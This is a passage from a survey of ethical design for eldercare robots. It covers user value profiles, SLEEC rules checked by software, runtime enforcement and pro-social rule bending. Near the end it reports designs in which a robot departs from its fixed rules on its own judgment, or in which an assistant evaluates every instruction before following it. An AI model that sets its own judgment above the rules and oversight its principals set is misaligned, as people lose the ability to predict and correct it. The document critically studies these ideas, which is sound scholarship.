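Misselhorn takes a fixed framework of values from the capability approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, because she doesn't want a robot that simply maximises whatever its user prefers. Capabilities are things people must be able to do or be in order to live well, and people are morally entitled to them. Examples are life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's senses and mind, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had already applied the approach to care robots in 2012. Misselhorn adds that people weigh capabilities differently at different stages of life, and that those who are not yet old find it hard to foresee how their own weighting will change, so the weights have to come from the user.

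Nussbaum's theory partly supports this use, because it concerns what people are able to do and leaves them free not to do it. Someone who could eat but chooses to fast has lost no capability, so a robot that respects a refusal can still serve the user's capability for health. But Nussbaum also holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each capability, and that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. A ranking contains no such minimum, and Misselhorn's design does not add one.

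In the first of four steps in Misselhorn's research plan, researchers interview older people about the values that matter to them in care and sort the answers by Nussbaum's capabilities. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* describes a long-running disagreement among designers over whether to begin with a set list or let values emerge from each setting. A set list includes values that many people consider important, but it may miss those specific to the setting. Misselhorn combines the two approaches, though an interviewer who sorts answers by capability could still lose a value that fits none of them.

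The researchers then turn the values into scenarios from daily care in which two or more of those values conflict. This approach is modelled on experimental philosophy, which surveys ordinary people on philosophical questions. An anonymous reviewer warned Misselhorn that people may judge a scenario differently when it is about themselves than when it is about somebody else. She leaves this question to experiments.

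In the third step, programmers convert the scenarios into algorithms that let the robot recognise and act on a user's value profile. This profile is a model of which values the user holds and how they weigh them. Misselhorn describes this step in two sentences, without a formula, although most of the technical difficulty is in this step.

Finally, the robot trains with its user by presenting scenarios through a text interface and building the profile from the user's choices. Misselhorn prefers this to inferring the profile from the user's behaviour, because collecting the necessary data might itself violate the user's privacy. After the training phase, the robot keeps adjusting the profile as the user rates its decisions, and the user can override it at any time. It also monitors itself, reports faults, and turns itself off if it has a serious safety problem.

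### Two users who stop moving

The people and numbers in the following example are invented. Ruth and Walter each live alone with a robot that asks them three questions during training.

| Scenario | Values in conflict | Ruth | Walter |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have been in the bathroom longer than usual. Should the robot ask if you are all right? | Health and autonomy | Yes | No |
| Should the robot send your blood pressure to the clinic every day? | Health and privacy | Yes | No |
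| Would you let the robot track you if you could then go out alone, instead of with a companion? | Autonomy and privacy | No | Yes |
| Inferred ranking | | Health, privacy, autonomy | Autonomy, privacy, health |

Suppose the robot gives the top value a weight of 3, the next 2 and the last 1. Suppose also that the longer someone stays still, the more a check is worth to their health, and that after 15 minutes it is worth as much as the intrusion costs, for someone who weighs health and autonomy equally. The robot then speaks after t minutes, where

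t = 15 × (weight of autonomy ÷ weight of health).

For Ruth this gives 15 × 1/3 = 5 minutes, and for Walter 15 × 3/1 = 45 minutes. If both stop moving in their armchairs at three o'clock, by twenty past the robot has asked Ruth whether she is all right and offered to call her daughter, but it has not yet disturbed Walter. At a quarter to four it quietly asks him if he needs anything. If Ruth doesn't answer, the robot may look at her through its camera because she ranks health above privacy, but under Walter's ranking it would keep the camera off.

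The inferred weights could be wrong, because Walter's three choices show the order of his values but not how much more he values one than another. Weights of 1.2, 1.1 and 1 would fit his answers equally well, but with them the robot would speak after 18 minutes instead of 45. Careless answers could also go unnoticed. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, six of which form a consistent ranking, so a user who pressed buttons at random would get a plausible profile three times out of four.

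The robot may also misjudge which value an answer reflects. Walter may have wanted to be left alone in the bathroom out of modesty, in which case his answer was about privacy and he might be glad of an early check in his armchair. Asking for his reasons would help. In *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) have users decide what to do in dilemmas and justify their choices, and model the users' ethical preferences from both the choices and the justifications.

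People may not know their preferences until the situation arises. In *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (2024), some residents insisted they did not need to speak to the robot, but wanted it to stay and chat once they had met it.

Misselhorn relies on later feedback to correct such errors, but for immobility, most feedback would concern responding too soon. Walter can tell the robot to wait longer each time it disturbs his nap, but he may be unable to tell it anything if it waits too long after he has a stroke. A robot that learned only from his complaints would gradually wait longer, whatever his values were.

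Even a correct profile helps only if the robot acts on it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes. These models process images as well as text, and roboticists use them to plan a robot's actions. By default, the models tended to favour safety over privacy. When prompted to prioritise a value that conflicted with their defaults, they chose a wrong action 80 per cent of the time on average. Each scene offers about seven actions, so if only one counts as right, random guessing would have been wrong only slightly more often. Language models labelled which value each action serves, so some of the errors may be disputable. Even so, a robot using such a model could treat Walter as if he had Ruth's values, despite having his profile in its prompt.

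### When people ask for too little

A user's values may themselves be a product of bad treatment. Nussbaum calls preferences adaptive when poverty, social conditions or oppression have deformed them. Misselhorn gives the example of old people who feel useless to society and believe they don't deserve certain treatments, or even that they have no right to live. Someone like this might rank health last, and a robot that followed the ranking would be slow to help.

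Misselhorn replies that adaptive preferences do not justify letting experts decide instead. Researchers should discuss people's values with them in interviews and focus groups rather than just record their first answers. The list of capabilities also helps, because it includes health even if the people interviewed think health is unimportant for someone like them.

This reply works for the design stage but not for the robot's eventual user, who took no part in those discussions and answers the training questions through a text interface. The list ensures that health appears in the profile, but not that it gets much weight. A nurse or social worker could go through the scenarios with the user and ask about worrying answers. Another remedy would be to limit what a profile can change. Poulsen (2019) would let care robots make ethical decisions only within predetermined situations. *The Runtime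 Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) lets users' preferences govern a system only inside limits set by law and safety rules. For Walter, such a limit might be a maximum delay of half an hour. Somebody other than Walter would have to choose that limit, so experts would regain some of the authority that Misselhorn took from them. That seems worth accepting, as long as the limits are wide and the user knows about them.

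### One user, living at home

Misselhorn intends her design for people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, and who want to stay at home rather than live in a care home. This restriction makes it much easier to argue for following the user's own ranking, but it excludes most people with dementia and most of the seven test situations that Ramanayake and Nallur collected. Someone who trains the robot at eighty may also develop dementia at eighty-four, and the design includes no way to detect that its user no longer belongs to the intended group.

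Relatives and carers are a problem for Misselhorn's premise. Normative individualism requires a decision to be justifiable to everyone it affects, and she counts relatives and carers among them, yet the profile contains only the user's values. She argues that the person in need of care should decide which values govern it. Family and friends can usually look after their own well-being, and she would not let the robot serve a wish to offend or injure others. This reasoning is convincing when Walter's daughter merely wishes that he accepted more help, but less so when a friend of Ruth's walks into view of a camera that only Ruth has agreed to.

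Other designers give carers more say. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) suggests that if a resident with diabetes asks a robot for candy, the robot could explain that it has to check with the caregiver first. It also recommends letting caregivers customise the robots, since they know each resident's needs. Misselhorn worries that carers and relatives may be tempted to impose their own moral views.

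A robot could instead hold a profile for each person and work out a compromise. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for public places such as shopping centres. Each user ranks considerations such as "give precedence to elderly people" from 1 to 5. In one example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. The robot evaluates each request by the other person's ranks. Alice gives elderly people a 2 and her own two conditions a total of 7, so Bob's request does not outweigh hers. Bob gives people with small children a 5 and elderly people a 4, so Alice's child alone outweighs his age, and the robot carries on with Alice. If the negotiation ends without agreement, the robot falls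 back on a rule such as first come, first served.

Reichert and colleagues simulated the system on every pairing of ten fictional users, with each person in a pair taking a turn as the one interrupting. All 90 outcomes matched those they had worked out by hand. This shows that the program applies the profiles correctly, but not that real people would accept the results. In a home, the system would also need a profile for every visitor.

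### Values that change

Misselhorn expects values to change, so her robot keeps learning after the training phase. Autili and colleagues apply the same idea to adaptive software in general. They argue that since designers can't know users' ethical preferences in advance, designers should specify how a system acquires and revises those preferences and leave their content open. Their paper is a research agenda and does not present a working system.

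It is hard to tell when a person's values have changed. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* reports that some residents' preferences were fairly stable while others' varied from day to day. If Ruth sends the robot away three mornings in a row, she may have come to value her independence more, or she may be in pain, depressed or tired of the robot's voice. A robot that updates her profile quickly will treat a bad week as a change of values, but slower updates will leave it acting on values she has given up. Misselhorn does not say how fast the profile should change. It might be safest for the robot to ask Ruth before making a lasting change to her profile, which would at least give her the chance to explain.

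### The robot as a moral avatar

In 2024, Misselhorn argued that a robot of this kind could act as its user's "moral avatar", a representation or extension of the user's moral character, and that this would enhance the autonomy of people in the intended group who want such a robot. They could live at home for longer, by values they endorse, and the avatar might protect their autonomy better than a relative or carer with strong opinions about how they should live.

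One objection draws on Kant's view of autonomy as the capacity to choose and act on moral principles. Someone who hands moral decisions to a machine seems to give up part of that capacity. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only in situations where the user can't, and that working through the training scenarios exercises the user's moral judgment. The user can also correct the robot at any time. Direct control by the user would not be enough, because a robot that waits for instructions cannot remind someone to take a medicine they are about to forget.

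These replies fit some situations better than others. The avatar decides for Walter when he is unconscious, but he can't correct it then, so the decision depends on the accuracy of his profile. If he is awake and refuses a tablet, he can decide for himself, and it isn't clear what the avatar adds. Suppose Ruth, who ranks health first, refuses her tablet one evening. Her profile is a reason to press her to take it, but her right to override the robot is a reason to drop the subject. Misselhorn describes the override as a way to correct decisions that don't match the user's profile, which leaves open what the robot should do when the profile is accurate and the user still objects.

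Coeckelbergh raises a different objection. He argues that care involves dependence and vulnerability, and that people who cling to their independence misunderstand what matters in care. Misselhorn finds this patronising towards people who sincerely want to decide for themselves. She accepts that nobody should be forced to use such a robot and that it must not leave its user isolated. The second condition is hard to meet because for some old people the carer is the only regular visitor.

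### What researchers have built since

Misselhorn's 2019 paper sets out a plan but reports no interviews, program or experiment, and it states that such an approach "has not yet been realized". Her 2024 article is still a proposal. Other researchers have since carried out parts of a similar plan, mostly for people with dementia, whom her design excludes.

The largest effort is a German project that ran from 2020 to 2023. *Ethical and Social Issues in Co-Intelligent Monitoring and Assistive Technologies*, by Schicktanz, Kirste and colleagues, reports interviews with ten people with dementia, ten relatives and ten health professionals, which yielded 44 values. The team grouped these into 18 core values and mapped how they support or oppose each other. One conflict was between the safety that relatives wanted and the autonomy that mattered to the person with dementia. This work corresponds closely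 to Misselhorn's first step and shows that it is feasible even with people who have some cognitive impairment.

The project also developed a way to score how well an assistive system complies with a set of values in a simulated environment. The method shows how the same strategy fares under different people's preferences. It could, for example, score a fixed 15-minute delay against both Ruth's ranking and Walter's. *Towards Measuring “Ethicality” of an Intelligent Assistive System* (2023) explains that the aim is not to find the one right way to build values into a machine. Schicktanz and colleagues tried the scoring in four simulated experiments on systems that help people with dementia find their way around a care home, and found non-obvious conflicts between values.

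In *Value preference profiles and ethical compliance quantification*, Buhr, Welsch and Shaukat (2024) present the profiles closest to Misselhorn's. They derived several typical profiles from 27 interviews with people with dementia and family caregivers, then ran them in a simulation. They suggest that people who have trouble communicating could one day choose the profile that fits them best. Choosing one of a few profiles is easier than answering a long series of scenarios, and researchers can test each profile beforehand. But a ready-made profile will fit some people badly, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to choose one, so a relative would probably choose for them.

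Nobody appears to have completed all four steps with a real user. That would mean training a robot with an older person, leaving it in their home for some weeks, and finding out whether they preferred its decisions to those of a robot with fixed settings.

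## Rules written with stakeholders and checked by computer

Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to write limits on a robot's behaviour as explicit rules. A rule could set, for example, the longest time the robot may leave Walter motionless in his armchair. These are called SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. The York researchers work with a group at the University of Toronto on software that checks the rules for mistakes.

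In this approach, people write the rules in a language close to English, and a program computes what the rules jointly require, permit and forbid. The Andersons' program instead derived a principle from an ethicist's verdicts.

### From a principle to a rule

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), Townsend, Paterson and colleagues explain the method using a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. They start from Ross's duties, which they leave unranked, and add principles from law, professional codes, AI guidelines and the customs of the user's community. A principle such as autonomy is too abstract for a robot to apply, so they look for a proxy, something concrete that can stand for it in this setting. Their proxy for autonomy is assent. A robot that asks before it acts, and stops if the user says no, respects autonomy in at least one definite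 way.

The group then matches each proxy to a robot function. A robot with speech recognition can find out whether the user assents, so a rule can refer to assent. If the robot can't find this out, the engineers must add a function that can, or the group must drop the rule.

The matching also shows which functions could violate a principle. An infrared motion sensor gives the robot little information about the user, while a camera-based one could record her undressed. The dressing robot can call a support team by video, but it also has a voice-only option because the user may be half dressed when she needs help.

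Once the group has a simple rule, its members ask what would go wrong if the robot always obeyed it. Opening the curtains on request respects autonomy but may expose someone who is undressed, so the rule needs an exception, which may need its own exception. Where two principles conflict, the group decides which matters more in that situation and records how the choice affects each principle. It then checks the longer rule for new problems, and stops when further exceptions would make no important difference.

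Townsend and colleagues want many kinds of people to take part, including users, carers, health practitioners, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and community leaders. They don't expect everyone to agree, and think discussion may even expose deeper disagreements. Participation makes the rules legitimate. It also partly answers Misselhorn's complaint about ethicists who decide on other people's behalf, although each user still lives with rules that a group wrote. The word "empathetic" also refers to the people who write the rules, since the robot has no empathy and they need some to imagine how its actions will affect a user.

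### The ALMI robot

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) fits this method into a five-stage process. The team first lists what the robot will be able to sense and do. Stakeholders then write the rules, and software checks the rules for contradictions and gaps. In the fourth stage, engineers build the rules into the robot, and in the fifth they verify that its design obeys them. A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one, and if the team can't solve it, they cancel the robot.

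One example is ALMI, a prototype that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It uses TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm from the Spanish company PAL Robotics. Potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona helped define its two tasks. ALMI helps the person cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and giving reminders about each step, and it calls emergency support after a fall or in a fire.

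The rule language distinguishes events, which happen at a particular moment, from measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them. A smoke alarm is an event, and whether the user is busy is a measure. A rule has the form

when [event] and [condition] then [response] within [time] unless [exception] then [other response].

The condition, the time limit and the exception are optional. The "unless" clause is called a defeater. It replaces the original response with another or, if it names no other response, simply suspends the rule. ALMI's rule about meals reads "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". In plain words, the three sample rules are:

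| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy, in which case it reminds them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The user does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes |

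Each rule looks sensible by itself, but the robot cannot always obey both R2 and R3. If the user falls at noon and does not assent to a call, R3 bars the robot from calling until 12.04. But if the smoke alarm sounds at 12.01, R2 requires a call by 12.03.

More generally, suppose the robot may not call until N minutes after the fall, and the alarm sounds t minutes after the fall. The robot must call by minute t + 2, so the rules clash if t + 2 ≤ N, which means the alarm sounds in the first N − 2 minutes. The paper gives two values for N. Its table of rules has four minutes, which produces a clash if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes, while its explanation has three, which produces one only in the first minute. The explanation is also too broad in describing a clash whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. If the fall is at 12.00 and the alarm sounds at 12.02, a robot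 with a three-minute bar could call just after 12.03 and still meet the 12.04 deadline.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the bar to one minute, so that it always ends before the two-minute deadline. This removes the contradiction, but if a person is on the floor and a smoke alarm is sounding, the robot might still have to wait a minute before calling anyone. Adding an exception for fires to R3 would remove the wait. They let the smoke alarm take priority over the bar when they describe how to build the rules into the robot, but the repaired rule contains no such exception.

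R3 has a worse fault. It treats a lack of assent as a refusal, so the robot must not call for help when a person is unconscious and cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call emergency support for an unresponsive person on the floor. Strictly, their table lifts the ban after four minutes, but even then R3 does not require a call. The fault arises because the rule uses assent as a proxy for autonomy, which works only while a person can give or withhold assent.

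The repaired rule, R3′, adds a measure of whether the user is responsive, and the prohibition now applies only when the user responds but does not assent.

| After a fall, the user | Under R3 | Under R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Assents to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

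The robot now needs a new function, which could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to detect a reply. The shorter ban on calling also protects a refusal less. After the minute ends, R3′ neither requires nor forbids a call for a conscious person who has said no, so the rule doesn't settle how long a robot should respect a refusal.

The repair is also easy to undo by mistake. In the passage on building the rules into the robot, the software blocks the call "unless humanAssents holds", with an exception for smoke alarms but no mention of responsiveness. This is probably a wording error, but a programmer who followed it would reintroduce the original fault.

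### How software finds such faults

The York group's checking method translates each rule into a process algebra with a ticking clock, a notation for systems that react to events over time. A program called a model checker then takes the rules in pairs and explores every way the two can play out together. It detects conflicts, where no robot could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule guarantees obeying the other. Calinescu and colleagues use this method to find the conflict between the smoke alarm rule and the ban on calling.

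The Toronto method checks all the rules together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that translates the rules into logic and searches for possible histories, which are lists of what happened and when. If every way of continuing a history breaks some rule, the rules conflict, and the tool displays the history and highlights the clauses responsible.

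The tool can also find two kinds of fault in rules that don't contradict each other. A set of rules is over-restrictive if it rules out something the robot should be able to do. In one of their examples, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall, then leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot can obey both rules, but it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay for half an hour if the designers want it to. A set is insufficient if the robot could obey every rule and still do something it should never do.

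The tool can find these faults only if people specify what the robot should be able to do and what it should never do. For example, it reports that R3 is over-restrictive only if someone has specified that the robot must be able to call for help when a person is unresponsive.

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI and a dressing robot. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. In less than a minute per system, the tool found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular circumstances, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restriction and 38 genuine gaps. ALMI's full set of 39 rules had three conflicts and one gap.

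This is good evidence that the tool finds errors that careful people miss. Most of the conflicts would be very hard to spot by reading, since each depended on a specific combination of circumstances. The evidence that outsiders could use the tool is weaker, because all the stakeholders co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from those who developed the method. None of the stakeholders were older people or carers.

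The gaps outnumber all the other faults combined, and 60 per cent of the repairs added a rule. The stakeholders discussed some possible gaps at length, such as rules that let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health. The tool can show that a set of rules allows this, but the stakeholders have to decide whether it is bad.

### What "unless" means to a machine

A robot that acts on rules in English needs a precise version of them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show how to translate them into ordinary logic. They read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". By itself this leaves open what happens when B is true, and the phrase "in which case C" settles it. Let m mean that it is mealtime and b that the user is busy, and let i and r be the obligations to inform the user and to remind them later. Rule R1, without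 its time limit, becomes

(m ∧ ¬b → i) ∧ (m ∧ b → r),

where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Standard logic programs can combine this formula with what the robot senses and derive what it must do. In the worst case this is a hard computation, since no known method is fast for every large set of rules, but the sets for care robots are small.

Things get trickier with two exceptions. Take a rule of the form "if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂". The translation is:

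- if C₀ is true and C₁ is false, do O₀;
- if C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, do O₁;
- if all three are true, do O₂.

The second exception therefore counts only when the first applies too. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention another way of grouping the clauses, under which O₂ would follow whenever C₀ and C₂ were true, whatever the value of C₁. The English sentence allows both readings, which can require different actions from a robot.

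The translation also treats every condition as either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) instead uses fuzzy logic, which lets a condition be partly true.

### Checking the robot's design

In the fifth stage, engineers describe the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language with an exact mathematical meaning. The York tools then check whether any behaviour the diagram allows would violate a rule. If so, they produce a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the robot breaks the rule.

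Calinescu and colleagues give a counterexample for ALMI, using an imagined design in which the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The user is free, and the robot tells them it is time for a meal. A minute later, the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot continues fetching them for three minutes before it stops. It then takes two more minutes to confirm that the user assents and to call emergency support. The call comes five minutes after the fall, but R3 allows only four.

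In this history, every sensor works and the user wants help. Ordinary testing would reveal the delay only if someone happened to stage a fall while the robot was busy in the kitchen. The model checker finds the delay without anyone having to think of that combination. Changing the design so that the robot drops the ingredients at once would fix the delay.

The proof applies only to the model, and Calinescu and colleagues list linking the model's concepts to the real robot's actions as an unsolved problem. Other tools can turn a verified model into program code, but the code still relies on the robot's perception. R3 takes effect when the robot detects a person on the floor. If the robot misidentifies a fallen man as a pile of laundry, the software never registers that event, so the robot can do nothing without breaking the rule as encoded.

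A user's consent may hold for days or weeks, while a robot updates its view of the room many times a second. Someone has to decide how often the robot should check whether the user still agrees.

### Enforcing the rules as the robot runs

Verification takes place before a robot goes into use, but *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate layer of software that enforces the rules while the robot is working. One part of the layer turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". A second part evaluates the rules and determines what the robot must do. A third translates this into tasks, which override the robot's existing plans. Because the layer is separate, staff could change a rule without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

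The scenario is set in a rehabilitation centre, where a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes follow an exercise programme and a strict diet. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot data such as heart rate and glucose trends. Nine rules govern the robot. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they can't eat now. If their glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. Some of the rules leave room for individual values in the way Misselhorn wants. The robot encourages a patient who complains of tiredness, but says nothing to one who prefers to exercise in silence.

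De Sanctis and colleagues tested the layer on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions. They used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with little computing power, and simulated what it perceived. The layer chose the expected action in every case, taking 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was still about a third of a second at around 300 clauses. The nine rules have only 23 clauses, so speed is not a problem.

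They also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics. The demonstration left out time limits, which that prototype could not yet handle. No patients took part in any of the tests.

The perfect score shows that the software carries out the rules as written. It could not have revealed a bad rule, because the expected answers came from the same rules, read in the same way. The rule demonstrated on ARI makes the difference clear. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule then has three exceptions, in this order:

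1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The software uses the translation by Troquard and colleagues, so the third exception counts only if the first two also apply. A patient who has completed every repetition and now has a painful knee gets the next exercise, while one who stopped early because of knee pain gets encouragement. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot does not interrupt a session when a patient merely lacks motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming. This may be safe, but the rule about physical problems does not cover most of the patients who have them.

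The mealtime rule is harder to defend. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds them. The exceptions concern patients who are asleep, then those in REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams), and finally those at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), for whom the robot alerts the nurse. Under the same reading, this last exception applies only to patients who are asleep and in REM sleep. For an awake patient at the same risk, the rule requires only a reminder to eat. The robot's ordinary monitoring might still alert staff, but the rule does not require it. Under the other grouping of the clauses, the robot would alert the nurse in both cases. A nurse who read the rule in English might well assume that it worked that way, but the 750 tests would count the reminder as correct.

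Four academics reviewed the rules, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules and worked in areas related to computer science. They improved the set in several ways. One objected to how the robot handled a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm, and after further revisions the robot now asks before keeping the door open. But no nurse, dietitian or patient reviewed the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues note that telling patients they can't eat between meals restricts their autonomy and dignity. Patients might have had views on this, and the method that Townsend and colleagues designed would have included asking them.

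### Obeying the rules and having good rules

The main limit of this approach is that a robot can provably obey its rules and still act badly, because the rules are wrong or don't cover the situation. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) says that nothing can be verified without precise, consistent and complete requirements, and that it is difficult to write down what seems obviously reasonable to people. A human carer would not need a rule to know that an unconscious man can't consent to an ambulance.

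The checks can show that the rules are consistent and that they cover a given list of concerns, but not that the list is complete or that the stakeholders weighed the values correctly. A group that agreed never to let patients disconnect their sensors could write that into a consistent set of rules, and a robot could follow it perfectly. Hooker and Kim's question to the Andersons, whether the experts' opinions match what is right, also applies to stakeholders.

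Troquard and colleagues write that the whole system still needs an ethical review. De Sanctis and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if the set of rules is incomplete or incorrect.

Townsend and colleagues argue that completeness is the wrong goal, because nobody can foresee every exception and a rule that contained them all would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation. They offer a procedure for adding exceptions as people discover the need for them, which ends when further work would no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule. They hope that discussion will settle many conflicts between values, but accept that we may have to live with some.

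This is a reasonable answer for a product that its makers keep revising, but in a home, the first user to encounter a missing exception may be injured. The stopping point is also subjective. A group's confidence could level off because its members have run out of ideas, especially if they all have similar backgrounds. Calinescu and colleagues recognise this problem and call for formal stopping criteria. They also suggest shared collections of rules for each type of application, so that a team building a new home robot would not have to relearn the lesson about unresponsive users.

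As another safeguard, Calinescu and colleagues say a team should cancel a robot if the stakeholders can't agree on its rules, if the rules require a function that the team can't build or afford, or if removing an objectionable function leaves the robot with little use. They count cancellation as a positive outcome because it keeps a robot that could violate norms out of people's homes and may expose gaps in regulation or technology.

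Hooker and Kim's objection that a machine already in a situation can't avoid choosing mostly does not apply to cancelling a project, because the team decides before any robot is alone with a resident. But cancelling means that some people will go without help that an imperfect robot could have given them. Someone must also have the power to stop a project after a company has spent money on it, and the five-stage process does not give anyone that power.

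Cancellation also works only for problems that somebody has noticed. ALMI's designers could repair R3 because someone thought of a person who falls and cannot answer. If nobody had, the designers could have shortened the bar to one minute, passed the conflict check, verified the design and put the robot into a home. The robot would then have had no duty to call for help for an unconscious user.

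## Giving the robot a character that lets it bend rules

In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur assume that rules such as ALMI's will always miss some exceptions, because designers can foresee every situation only in small, closed systems. Like Misselhorn, they consider learning purely from examples too unpredictable, and it needs a lot of reliable data. Their robot follows fixed rules most of the time, but can depart from a rule when expert opinion is against that rule.

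### Carers who break rules

The idea comes from research on employees. Morrison used the term pro-social rule breaking for intentionally breaking a rule for another person's benefit. Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2022), in *Immune moral models?*, note that 60 per cent of the rule-breaking in Morrison's study had this motive. They also cite a study in which emergency medical staff were likely to deviate from protocol when it did not fit a patient's immediate needs. The Dublin group now mostly uses the term rule bending instead.

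Eldercare staff bend rules too. *Putting patients first* (Hertzberg, Magelssen and Heggestad, 2024) describes home-care staff in three Norwegian municipalities, where a formal decision fixes how much help each patient gets. All the staff in the study gave more help than the decision stipulated, and they also ignored some other rules when they thought a patient would benefit. One drawback was that the boundaries of the job became unclear. Residents also have reasons to want flexibility. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* describes people who felt controlled when staff put rules and routines ahead of residents' needs.

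But some rules protect the person from the carer. Dutch law restricts involuntary care for people with dementia. In *Caregivers' Experiences With Involuntary Oral Care for Individuals With Dementia*, a case manager explains that carers may not lock a client's medicine away, so they put it on a high shelf, which the client can technically still reach. Using the shelf fits Morrison's definition just as well as the extra care in Norway does, so a good intention is not enough to justify a robot bending a rule. Some nurses apply further tests. According to *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, they find a workaround acceptable in an emergency, when they know the patient, or when it is within their own competence. Others consider workarounds unsafe or professionally risky.

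Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur looked for such tests by surveying 156 people, who imagined allocating COVID-19 vaccines. The rule reserved the doses for a risk group, but giving some to celebrities might persuade sceptics to get vaccinated. On average, participants would reschedule up to 50 per cent of the people who would have to wait if those people faced a low risk, and up to 22 per cent if the risk was high. The share of sceptics the celebrities had to persuade averaged at least 33 per cent and did not differ significantly between risk levels. Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that a machine should bend a rule only if the benefit is high and the harm is low.

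That condition is sensible, but the survey supports it only weakly. These two questions gave participants no option to refuse to break the rule. The participants were also internet users with an average age of 33, not carers, and they were thinking about vaccines rather than a resident.

### Virtue ethics as a design idea

Nallur connects rule bending with virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges conduct mainly by the character behind it. People learn to act well by watching others who do, and someone with a settled character is fairly predictable even without rules. Nallur argues that earlier machines inspired by virtue ethics only learned from examples, which made them flexible but hard to predict. Giving them a character should make them somewhat more predictable, and people already tend to attribute character to machines. In the Dublin robot, an experienced care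 practitioner serves as the virtuous example, and a few numerical settings serve as the character.

This is a thin version of virtue. A virtue is usually understood as a balance between two extremes, but some of the Dublin characters are deliberately extreme. The robot's character is also programmed in rather than acquired through practice. And a stable character can be a bad one. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes this point about artificial agents in general, saying that character contributes to robustness but doesn't guarantee goodness.

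*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) puts more weight on learning. It treats a virtue as a habit that a program learns by trial and error and keeps when its incentives or partners change. One method it discusses penalises the program for straying from a template of how often a virtuous agent would choose, for example, the honest action. In a simple role-playing game, a heavier penalty brought the program's behaviour closer to the template. Ghasemi and Crowley's own proposal is a roadmap without experiments. In it, a filter removes every action that violates a non-negotiable safety constraint before the program uses its virtues to choose among the rest, whereas the Dublin robot treats all its rules as bendable.

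*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes principles for an AI assistant, based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, under which the assistant evaluates every instruction rather than treating it as a command. A care robot following these principles would give a resident's refusal no special weight. The Dublin design is more deferential, since the robot follows the resident's instruction whenever its ethical software finds several actions equally acceptable.

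### Inside the medication robot

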